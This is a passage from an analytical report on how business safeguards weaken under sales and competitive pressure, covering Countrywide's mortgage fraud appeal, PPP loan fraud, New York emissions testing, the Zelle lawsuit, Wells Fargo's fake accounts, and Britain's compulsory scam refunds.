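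But the judge excluded the defendants' evidence that Countrywide's other loans were about as bad. The government argued that selling other bad loans is no defence to fraud. That is a reasonable rule for a fraud trial, but it leaves unclear how much damage the missing underwriters did. Finding out would require a comparison with similar loans that an underwriter had reviewed.

Employing underwriters did not guarantee that bad loans were stopped either. Cassandra Daniels, an underwriter at a Countrywide branch near Chicago until 2007, told the Center for Public Integrity that managers overruled her when she rejected suspicious loans and that sales staff called her "The Decline Queen". Her account concerns a different programme and has not been tested in court. If it is accurate, separating screening from sales achieves little when the screener's managers want more loans approved.

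Countrywide had also promised to buy back defective loans, so it remained partly responsible for them. That promise would deter a careless lender only if buyers found the defects. Suppose a bad loan costs its owner $50,000 and buyers catch one in ten. The lender then expects to lose $5,000 on each bad loan it sells, compared with $50,000 on each one it keeps.

### What the appeal decided

Edward O'Donnell, a former Countrywide executive who had objected to the programme, sued in 2012, and the government joined the case. At the trial in 2013, Mairone testified, "There was no scheme" (Smith, 2013, *No fraud in mortgage Hustle, former exec claims*). She said that Countrywide had assessed the risks beforehand and had plans in case something went wrong. Her lawyers also argued that "investment quality" was a technical term, so she did not learn from warnings about quality in the ordinary sense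 that loans fell short of that standard.

In October 2013 the jury found Mairone and the bank liable for fraud. The judge later imposed penalties of $1 million on her and $1.27 billion on the bank. He upheld the verdict and rejected her defence in *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* (Rakoff, 2015). He noted that she had admitted that parts of the quality reports bore on the quality of the loans, and he called the programme a "massive and intentional fraud".

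In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the verdict against Countrywide. They compared the company to a manufacturer that signs a five-year contract in good faith, runs into trouble and knowingly ships substandard parts without saying so. Such a breach of contract is fraud only if the manufacturer never meant to keep its promise when it signed, or if it lied later. Countrywide had signed its contracts before the programme began. The government had not tried to prove that the company was planning to break them when it signed, and it identified no later false statement.

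The court had to read the evidence in the government's favour, and on that reading it saw an intentional breach of contract. It therefore did not confirm the government's version of events, but nor did it find that the loans were good or that managers were unaware of the problems. It left open whether silence can be fraud when a seller has a duty to speak, because the trial judge had not put that theory to the jury. Because it reversed the verdict, it did not need to decide whether the jury should have heard the excluded evidence or whether the penalties were too high. It also left open whether the law used in the case, which penalises fraud that affects a federally insured bank, applies when the affected bank committed the fraud itself.

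*Second Circuit Reverses $1.3 Billion Penalty, Finding That Countrywide Did Not Defraud* (2016), a client memo from the law firm Davis Polk, advised that the government could still win similar cases by proving dishonest intent when the contract was signed or false statements afterwards. It is harder to hold a lender liable for fraud if it made honest promises and let its standards slip later, which is how safeguards usually erode.

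### Pandemic loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program removed more of the lender's risk than a mortgage sale does. From April 2020, private lenders made about $793 billion in loans to help small businesses keep paying their staff. The government guaranteed the loans in full and forgave most of them. Lenders at first earned a 5% fee on loans up to $350,000, so a $20,000 loan brought in $1,000. In 2021 the fee for small loans rose to $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was less. A lender concerned only with its own profit had little reason to refuse anyone, apart from the risk of penalties for breaking the rules.

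*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan, 2023) counts four signs of possible fraud in PPP loans: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with what the business had told another government programme. None of these proves fraud. A self-employed person, for example, may have no registered company. But the signs clustered together at certain online lenders, and the rate of suspicious loans among online lenders was about four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the PPP.

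A congressional subcommittee investigated several of these companies and published its findings in December 2022. It reported that Blueacorn, which processed applications for lenders, had received more than $1 billion in fees and spent less than 1% of that on preventing fraud.

The companies argued that the government had asked for speed. The rules let lenders rely on borrowers' own certifications, and a business with no customers might not have survived weeks of checks. Online lenders also served many very small firms that had trouble getting help from banks, so they may have attracted more fraud for reasons unrelated to their own checks. This defence explains a good deal of the fraud, because the programme began without some basic safeguards, but not why some online lenders had far fewer suspicious loans than others under the same rules.

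## What competition does to standards

A company that keeps a strict check can lose customers to a rival that has dropped it. If one lender asks a borrower for more documents, for example, the borrower can apply to another. Competition can also strengthen safeguards if customers look for the safer company. Which happens depends largely on what customers can see and who pays for the harm.

### Two apps and one check

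Suppose two payment apps share a million customers, each worth $10 a year in profit. Both apps run an identity check that keeps out thieves. If only one app drops the check, 100,000 customers switch to it because signing up is easier. Without the check, fraud costs $4 per customer, but the app pays only $1 of that. Victims and other companies bear the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

The table shows one app's yearly profit in three versions of this game. In the second version, the app has to pay the full $4. In the third, it pays $1 again, but customers can see which app is safer, so the 100,000 switch to the one that kept its check.

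| This app | Its rival | Customers want easy sign-up | App pays for all fraud | Customers can see safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the check | Keeps it | $5.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Drops the check | Keeps it | $5.4m | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Keeps the check | Drops it | $4.0m | $4.0m | $6.0m |
| Drops the check | Drops it | $4.5m | $3.0m | $4.5m |

In the first version, each app earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $4.5 million instead of the $5 million it would earn if both kept it. Both would be better off if a regulator forced them to keep it. A single app serving all one million customers would also keep the check, since it would earn $10 million with it and $9 million without it (assuming the check does not put people off payment apps altogether).

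Changing either payoff makes keeping the check the better choice, again whatever the rival does. This can happen even if the app pays for only part of the fraud. An app gains by dropping its check only if fraud costs it less than $1.67 per customer when its rival has kept the check, or less than $2 when the rival has dropped it. Between $1.67 and $2, each app does best by copying the other, so two identical markets could end up with different standards depending on which app moved first.

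### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. It fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. This satisfies the driver but harms the people who breathe the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Losing a customer could be expensive, because garages often repair the cars they test. The state's penalties were a weaker threat. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109.

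On average, garages passed 93% of cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. That is roughly one more pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had the largest effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

Several comparisons suggest that competition made garages more lenient, although the researchers did not observe any cheating, and busy areas might have had better-maintained cars or more skilful mechanics. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

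The best evidence is that competition weakened the test much less for newer cars, whose rules made cheating harder. A mechanic can erase a car's fault record before a test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has had time to look for problems. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators still reset, but newer cars were allowed only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars.

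New garages became more lenient in response to rivals, by about four times as much as established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants led the race to the bottom, but their estimates also show that new garages without nearby rivals were about one percentage point stricter than established ones. By those estimates, a new garage would become more lenient than an established one only once it had about five rivals nearby, and the average garage had fewer than two.

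These effects are small. Studies of an older tailpipe test, which was easier to cheat, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was nearly that common in New York, having rivals on the same street explains little of it. But even a garage with no close neighbours competes with others a short drive away, so the comparison probably understates the full effect of competition.

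### New lenders and subprime mortgages

Mortgage lenders can also compete by being lenient, though they may lose money if the borrower defaults. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million American mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to compare changes in rejection rates across 387 metropolitan areas, allowing for house prices, incomes and unemployment.

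In the subprime market, which served riskier borrowers, established lenders rejected fewer applicants as new lenders gained market share. The new lenders had slightly lower borrowing costs, paying about 2.7% interest on their liabilities compared with 2.9% for established lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues argue that local lenders were "forced" to lower their standards to keep up.

When the total number of lenders rose by about 65%, subprime lenders' rejection rate fell by about 3 percentage points, from an average of around 50%. The number of lenders had no clear effect in the prime market, where borrowers have longer credit histories that any lender can look up.

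A lower rejection rate can be good for borrowers, and the economists acknowledge that the benefits of wider access to credit are hard to measure. However, in the areas where applications grew fastest, rejection rates fell more and missed payments later rose more sharply. This makes it less likely that the lenders had simply stopped turning away good borrowers.

Across prime and subprime lenders together, however, established lenders rejected more applicants as new lenders arrived. The economists explain that people turned down by one lender apply to the next, so with more lenders, each gets more applications from bad risks. The journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), puts more emphasis on growing demand for loans, and its abstract does not mention new lenders. The evidence that new lenders pushed standards down is therefore weaker than the evidence that standards fell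 during the boom.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in an online game as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

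Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even with a maximum of 90%, a player could do better by copying a reckless rival. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could expect 6.8 units by always choosing Unsafe too, but 5.4 by always choosing Safe. If both always chose Safe, each could expect 59. The payment apps face the same problem when fraud costs them between $1.67 and $2 per customer.

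The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support two predictions the researchers had made in advance: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

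They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have an estimated chance of about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. Some AI developers' safety rules include clauses about rivals that would permit a similar response.

The result in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being a step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

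Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a weak safeguard on a platform mostly hurts other people. And choices made over a few minutes for a £2 prize may be a poor guide to how a company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect behaves.

### Zelle's race with Venmo

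The game's first version resembles the accusations against Zelle, the payment network. Early Warning Services, which is owned by seven large American banks, launched Zelle in 2017 to compete with apps such as Venmo and Cash App. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that the rush to market "made the Zelle network an obvious conduit for fraudulent activity" (Bloomberg Law, *NY’s Attorney General Picks Up Zelle Fraud Fight From CFPB*, 2025). No court has yet decided whether her allegation is true.

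According to the complaint, Early Warning made it easy to register without proper verification. Users could link several identifiers, such as email addresses or phone numbers, to one bank account, and could register the same identifier at several banks. Recipients got the money immediately, so it was usually gone by the time victims realised what had happened. The complaint also says Early Warning did not require refunds for customers tricked into paying scammers. Kelley Drye's *NY AG Zeroes in on Zelle with Lawsuit* describes these alleged flaws, but notes that the state has redacted much of the complaint.

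Insurance Journal's *New York AG Sues Zelle, Claims Lax Security Led to $1 Billion* (2025) describes one victim who sent $1,477 to an account called "Coned Billing" after a caller threatened to cut off his electricity, and another who paid $2,600 for a puppy and said neither Chase nor Zelle would help him. New York Attorney General Letitia James says banks sometimes ignored complaints and Zelle let known fraudsters stay on the network. She puts consumers' losses at more than $1 billion.

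Accounts of the complaint differ on whether Early Warning introduced a set of basic safeguards in 2019. JURIST's *New York AG brings corporate fraud charges against payment platform Zelle* says that the company developed them in July of that year but held them back until 2023. Kelley Drye says that the company introduced them in 2019, later abandoned them and brought them back in 2023. This was erosion if Kelley Drye is right, but a long delay in introducing the safeguards if JURIST is.

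Both accounts agree that Early Warning had safeguards in place in 2023, after federal investigations had begun. According to the complaint, reported fraud losses then plummeted. This suggests that the safeguards worked and could have prevented some of the earlier losses, although banks and customers may also have become more careful.

Early Warning calls the lawsuit a "political stunt". It says more than 99.95% of payments go through without a report of fraud, which it describes as the best record in the industry. The remaining share is small, but it could still mean up to 500,000 fraud reports for every billion payments. The figure leaves out fraud that nobody reported, and it doesn't show how much fraud the delayed safeguards would have stopped.

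The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning and three of its owners (Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo) in December 2024. It dropped the case in March 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting back the agency, and gave up the right to bring the same claims again. James sued Early Warning alone in August 2025.

On July 20, 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond allowed nearly all of the state's lawsuit against Early Warning, which runs Zelle, to proceed. Early Warning had argued that it only runs a network and is not responsible for what criminals do on it. She found that the state had adequately alleged misconduct by the company itself in designing, running and marketing Zelle. At this stage she had to assume that the state's allegations were true, as Consumer Finance Monitor stresses, so the ruling does not confirm them. 中财网's *Zelle拒安全措施致10亿诈骗 纽约法官要求必须应诉*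 (2026) reports that Early Warning said it would appeal.

Even if New York proves everything it alleges about Zelle's design, it will be hard to tell how much of the problem came from competition. Zelle's rivals had weaknesses too. Regulators found serious gaps in Cash App's identity checks, and its owner, Block, agreed to pay 46 states $45 million over claims that it had misled users about safety and failed to protect them, according to Law360's *Block To Pay $45M To End State Claims Over Cash App Fraud*. Each company could have weakened its checks to keep up with the others, or each could have had weak checks simply because customers bore most of the losses.

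### When safety wins customers

Zelle advertised its service as "backed by the banks, so you know it's secure", which suggests that people want safe payments. But people choosing an app cannot see how well it verifies its users, so they rely on what the company tells them. If they believe the slogan, a company can win cautious customers without paying for a better safeguard.

Competition tends to work better when customers can judge quality for themselves. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once, for example, and Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors kept more goods in stock. But even here the evidence is mixed, since other studies found that factories and retailers facing more competition held less stock.

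Buyer protection in online payments makes part of a safeguard visible. A shopper buying a camera from a stranger cannot tell whether the seller is honest, but can read the payment service's refund promise before paying. Because the service pays when a sale goes wrong, buyer protection changes both payoffs in the game.

A refund promise still has to attract enough customers to cover its cost. Suppose a service earns $1 on each $50 purchase, and one purchase in 200 is fraudulent. Refunding the victims costs an average of 25 cents per purchase, so the service needs a third more purchases to earn as much as before. If it also halves fraud by screening out dishonest sellers, it needs only about 14% more, not counting the cost of screening. Unlike a slogan alone, the promise therefore gives the service a reason to improve its other safeguards.

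## What kept safeguards in place inside companies

Someone inside a company has to run its safeguards and defend them against colleagues with sales targets. Large companies usually give this job to a risk function, whose staff work to limit losses and harm and don't sell or build the product. Risk functions differ in whether they can stop a bad product or only object to it in writing.

### What a strong risk manager is worth

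The best measurements come from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of US banking assets in 2007.

Four of the six parts of their index concern the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank. They record whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two record whether the board committee that oversees risk has an independent member who has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average bank's committee. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, combines the six parts into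 a single number, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible.

In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, but over the whole period the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

The economists measured each bank's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. They compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008. Banks with stronger risk functions had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% less tail risk. Banks with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference disappeared once the economists accounted more fully for bank size.

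Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days, so this would reduce the fall to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which looks like a real but modest benefit.

But perhaps a cautious bank both lends carefully and appoints a prominent risk manager, who makes no difference to the lending. One of the study's results gives this some support. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a crisis.

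Ellul and Yerramilli tested the objection by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in caution between banks. Higher scores still went with lower risk. But a bank could become more cautious and promote its risk manager at the same time, so they also predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks. Most banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and one bank's growing caution could not have caused the average increase among banks of similar size. Higher predicted scores also went with lower risk.

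That test assumes that the increase at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk. This is open to doubt, because banks of the same size may share regulators, investors and lines of business. The economists think that both explanations matter, and claim only that changes in caution cannot explain the whole link.

They also found that companies with strong risk functions had higher share returns only during the crisis. In ordinary years, investors did not seem to reward these companies, although their operating profits were somewhat higher. A chief executive who judged the risk department by the share price would have had little reason to protect it in an ordinary year.

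### Pay as a sign of power

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk departments partly offset the careless screening that came with easy loan sales. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study found lower default rates at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the five best-paid executives' total pay. But elsewhere in the same article, they say a similar measure in that study captures the chief financial officer's power. The result is therefore safer to treat as evidence about executives who control risk or money than about risk managers alone.

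The study relied on the credit-score cutoff of 620, so Bubb and Kaufman's objection applies to it too. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013), in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, answer the objection with evidence from New Jersey and Georgia. The jump in defaults at 620 disappeared when laws against predatory lending made it hard to sell loans in those states, and it came back after the states weakened the laws. This makes it more likely that loan sales affected screening, but it doesn't show that high pay gives a risk manager influence, because a company that already listens to its risk manager may pay that person more.

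The basis for pay also matters. TD Bank's anti-money-laundering officers took credit in their self-assessments for keeping to a flat budget, and a higher salary would not have changed that.

These studies measure losses to lenders and investors. A risk function can be good at preventing those losses and still miss harm to customers, as Wells Fargo's did.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how staff at the bank, one of America's largest, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and their lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The company was investigating itself, and no court tested the findings. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls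 such inquiries only "nominally" independent, and notes that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting against all four directors. The directors had an interest in blaming managers who had left, though they also criticised the board for acting too slowly.

The retail division, called the Community Bank, set targets for the number of products that branches sold, and usually raised them every year. Its managers called these "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet the targets. Staff could check their progress daily on a scorecard, and regular reports ranked districts and regions. Each January the division ran a campaign with higher daily targets.

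Each new target started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used. Suppose a region sells 100 accounts, 80 of them to people who want one. If the target rises by 5% a year and demand stays the same, the number of unwanted accounts must rise by 25% in the first year, from 20 to 25, and reach about 48 after five years.

As a safeguard against this, the bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded, and cut some managers' bonuses if the share fell too low. But managers came to treat the minimum as a target. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona region, told a subordinate to stay above 87.5% and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Some employees inflated the share by moving a customer's money from one account to another, sometimes to one the customer had never authorised. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million accounts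 that staff might have opened and funded in this way.

Across the division, the funded share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank eased its targets and began monitoring sales more closely. Allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell. The timing fits the view that the targets caused the cheating, though closer monitoring makes the number of allegations an imperfect measure of cheating.

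### A risk officer who worked for the business

Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's own risk officer, reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a "dotted line", a weaker secondary reporting line, to the bank's central risk staff. Witnesses told the investigators that she was "running interference" for Tolstedt and filtering the information that reached those staff.

A reasonable argument for placing risk staff inside a business is that they see problems early and understand the products, while a distant department may know neither the staff nor the customers. Wells Fargo's management believed this, and thought the arrangement had helped the bank get through the 2008 financial crisis with relatively little damage. But a division head had more reason to listen to warnings about bad loans, which eventually cost the division money, than to warnings about accounts customers didn't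 want, which helped it meet its targets.

In September 2012 Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, asked the Community Bank to explain to a committee of senior executives whether sales targets were driving staff away and leading to sales that customers didn't need. He found that the presentation was full of jargon and had few figures. When Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, talked to him about sales pressure, Tolstedt told her to stop. Loughlin thought this "ridiculous" but could not give Tolstedt orders.

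Managers also interpreted the evidence too favorably. By 2013 Wells Fargo's community banking division was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, roughly 1% of its staff. John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive, concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly, but the 1% included only employees the bank had caught. If it caught one in five, about 5% of the staff would have been cheating each year.

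Even Loughlin became convinced during 2014 that the Community Bank was fixing the problem, and in February 2015 the bank's report to the board downgraded the risk from "High" to "Medium". Allegations were falling, but the division had still fired 1,327 people for sales misconduct in 2014. Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. That month, managers told the board's risk committee about 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the division's total. Wells Fargo's directors say they learned only from the September 2016 settlements that about 5,300 people had been fired over five years.

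A risk officer outside the business needs to report to the board and have access to the business's raw data and staff without first having to ask the person under scrutiny. Reporting to the board alone would not have been enough, because the division had helped write the summaries the board received.

### The power to stop a release

In most companies a product launches unless somebody senior objects. Under a release veto, it can't launch until a named person approves it. Countrywide's underwriters once had a similar power over individual loans.

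Loughlin had no such power over the Community Bank. He could try to persuade Tolstedt, or take the problem to Stumpf or the board. The January campaign ran for about ten years although senior regional managers complained that it produced bad sales. According to one witness, the division hesitated to end it because Tolstedt was "scared to death" of hurting the whole year's figures. Someone outside the division with a veto might have stopped the campaign, but Stumpf strongly supported sales targets and might have overruled the veto.

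A veto can also make a company too cautious. A risk officer who is blamed for every harmful release but gets no credit for good ones has a reason to block nearly everything. Colleagues then look for ways around the veto or persuade the chief executive to override it. One compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the risk officer only in a signed document copied to the board.

The bank studies provide no evidence for giving risk officers a veto, because the index does not record whether they had one. The argument for vetoes relies on examples such as Countrywide.

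### Who sets the budget

If the head of a business unit pays for its checks, cutting them improves that person's results. A board can remove this incentive by setting the risk budget itself. Wells Fargo's board approved large budget increases for the central risk department for 2014 to 2016, after the consultancy McKinsey reviewed how the bank managed risk.

The money did not solve the problem quickly. In July 2014 a new policy made the central department responsible for overseeing sales practices, but nobody there took charge of this work until 2015. The central staff still depended on the Community Bank for information.

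TD Bank's flat budget and Meta's revenue guardrail show other ways a budget can fail. Even a well-staffed safeguard is weak if its staff may act only when doing so costs the company little revenue. The bank index does not measure budgets, so it cannot show how much difference they make.

### Who hears complaints

Wells Fargo's internal investigators seem to have been independent. The directors found no sign that the investigators felt pressure to drop cases or that the business could overrule their findings. The investigators looked into individual employees, many of whom the bank fired.

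In August 2004 a manager in the group also examined why staff were manipulating sales. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager's report concluded that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several people in the Community Bank. A memo to Tolstedt that December omitted the report's content, and the investigation found no evidence that anyone escalated it further. The bank abolished the targets in 2016.

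Other departments each had part of the evidence. Human resources recorded complaints but had no system for combining them. The auditors rated the checks on sales misconduct "Effective" because the bank was finding and firing offenders. They judged the bonus plans mainly by reading the documents rather than by interviewing branch staff. In 2012 the head of investigations emailed a warning about a worsening trend, but one auditor who received it assumed that the sender was already dealing with the problem. Rasmussen described this weakness in layered defences.

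Some branch staff also interfered with complaints by entering false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey unhappy customers. One branch manager and her employees deleted at least 192 numbers.

A complaint channel also fails if people risk retaliation for using it. Wells Fargo's employment lawyers reviewed the files of 885 people who had either been disciplined within a year of calling the bank's ethics line or told the media that the bank had retaliated against them. They found "concerns" in eight files, which the directors' own lawyers were still checking when the directors published their findings.

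### Rebuilding under a growth cap

Wells Fargo ended product sales targets in October 2016 and introduced bonuses based on customer service. It began emailing customers to confirm that they had authorised new accounts, and planned 15,000 to 20,000 branch visits a year, including some by mystery shoppers posing as customers. It also moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017.

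The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior executives' pay. This included the 2016 bonuses and part of an earlier share award for eight senior executives, among them the heads of risk, law, human resources and audit. Two years before, Loughlin had considered whether the sales problems should reduce anyone's pay for 2014. He called it a "close call" and recommended no cuts. A penalty then would have been much smaller, but it would have come while the targets were still in force.

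The bank was under a growth cap from 2018 to 2025. It had already dropped its sales targets and begun to move its risk staff, but those changes were not enough to avoid the cap. A company can redraw its reporting lines in a few months, but it takes much longer to show that the people in the new positions find problems and get them fixed.

### Companies that acted without being forced

The New England bank ended its trial of sales-based pay on the advice of its own risk staff, and Google reduced the number of ads in its mobile search results after experiments on how users learn to ignore ads. Both companies gave up income they could have collected that quarter.

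Both companies had measured the damage and would have paid for it themselves. The people who measured it could also get a decision from someone with authority over the product. Wells Fargo's investigators had found the cause of the bank's problem by 2004, but their report did not reach anyone willing to change the targets.

That 2004 report also described two other banks that dismissed far fewer employees for cheating after revising their sales incentives. This suggests that Wells Fargo had a practical alternative, although fewer dismissals could also mean that a bank was looking less hard for cheating. None of these examples shows a company accepting a lasting loss purely to protect outsiders.

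### Which arrangements have measured support

The evidence is strongest for giving the chief risk officer high rank and pay, and for having an active board committee with financial experience. But the index combines all six features, so it cannot show which of them made the difference, and its results concern banks' own losses. The case for moving risk staff out of the businesses they check, and for release vetoes, protected budgets and independent complaint channels, rests mainly on failures such as Wells Fargo's. Nobody in these cases compared similar companies with and without these arrangements, and companies where they worked would rarely have been investigated.

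## What kept safeguards in place from outside

A company can take back the power it gives its risk staff. Outsiders can make that expensive by charging the company for the harm its customers do, requiring every competitor to run the same check, or threatening a penalty larger than what the company would save by skipping the check.

In the formula for the blocking threshold, charging a company for harm raises L, the loss from admitting a bad customer. When all competitors use the same check, each loses fewer customers over it, because a customer who dislikes it can't avoid it by switching. A penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh what a company saves by skipping the check. If a company saves $10 million a year this way and expects a $50 million fine once every ten years, it comes out $5 million a year ahead on average.

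### Chargebacks and limits on fraud

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card can take the money back from the merchant's bank, which normally recovers it from the merchant. A shop that sends a $100 camera to a thief with a stolen card therefore loses both the camera and the $100. PayPal built its early fraud checks under pressure from losses like these.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also limit the share of a merchant's payments that may end in fraud or disputes. A merchant over the limit faces extra charges and can eventually lose the ability to take cards. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a shop has 95 disputes a month on 10,000 payments. Six more frauds of $100 each would cost the shop $600 directly and push it over the limit, putting all its card sales at risk. The network can enforce the limit by contract, without action by a court or regulator.

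The limit has weaknesses. The shop could get back under it by adding 1,000 tiny legitimate payments, because its 101 disputes would then be 0.92% of payments instead of 1.01%. The networks can also count only disputed payments, and most of the money teenagers spent in Facebook's games never showed up in chargebacks.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Chargebacks don't cover bank transfers. If Ruth lived in Britain and sent her deposit to a fake landlord by transfer, her bank could once have refused a refund because she had authorised the payment. British banks call this kind of scam authorised push payment fraud. Many had signed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 those banks returned 68% of the money their customers lost to it. Other firms returned 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Both figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*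 (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to refund most scam victims who pay by domestic transfer. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can also refuse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not people who send money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange.

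Splitting the cost closed a gap in the voluntary code. A bank that opened an account for a swindler had generally paid nothing when he used it to take money from other banks' customers. Now the bank that had failed to spot the fake landlord would pay half of Ruth's loss.

The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Frontier Economics found that the lower limit still covers more than 95% of the money in eligible claims.

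In the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of eligible losses, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The industry body UK Finance also counts international and business payments. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, on this wider count, customers lost £316 million in the first half of 2026 (the matching sums are a coincidence) and got back £205.7 million, or 65%.

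### Whether the refunds reduced fraud

Frontier Economics compared the first year of compulsory refunds with April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for the rule. The value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, was 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. But losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance figures reported by Payment Expert (2026).

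Frontier Economics counts a scam on the day the victim pays, whereas UK Finance counts it on the day the bank closes the claim. A victim who paid into a fake investment in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025 therefore appears in different years in their figures. Frontier Economics also left out losses that victims reported more than six months after paying, to compare recent scams fairly with older ones. UK Finance (2026) objects that this misses many romance and investment scams, which can go on for months or years.

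The two counts can therefore both be right about 2025, but the latest figures are less encouraging. In the first half of 2026, UK Finance recorded 25% more cases than a year earlier and 22% higher losses. Old scams coming to light are unlikely to explain much of that increase, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the goods usually never arrive and most victims should notice fairly soon. Victims may be reporting more because they now expect a refund. Some of the growth may be in cases the rule doesn't cover, since the regulator's count of eligible claims has been fairly steady. The early fall in fraud may also have been temporary.

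The evidence that the rule changed how firms behaved is better. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the refunds, which were "the main driver behind the investment". The firm built new detection models, started holding riskier payments, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded victims mostly described smaller changes, except in their checks on accounts that receive money, where they too faced a new cost.

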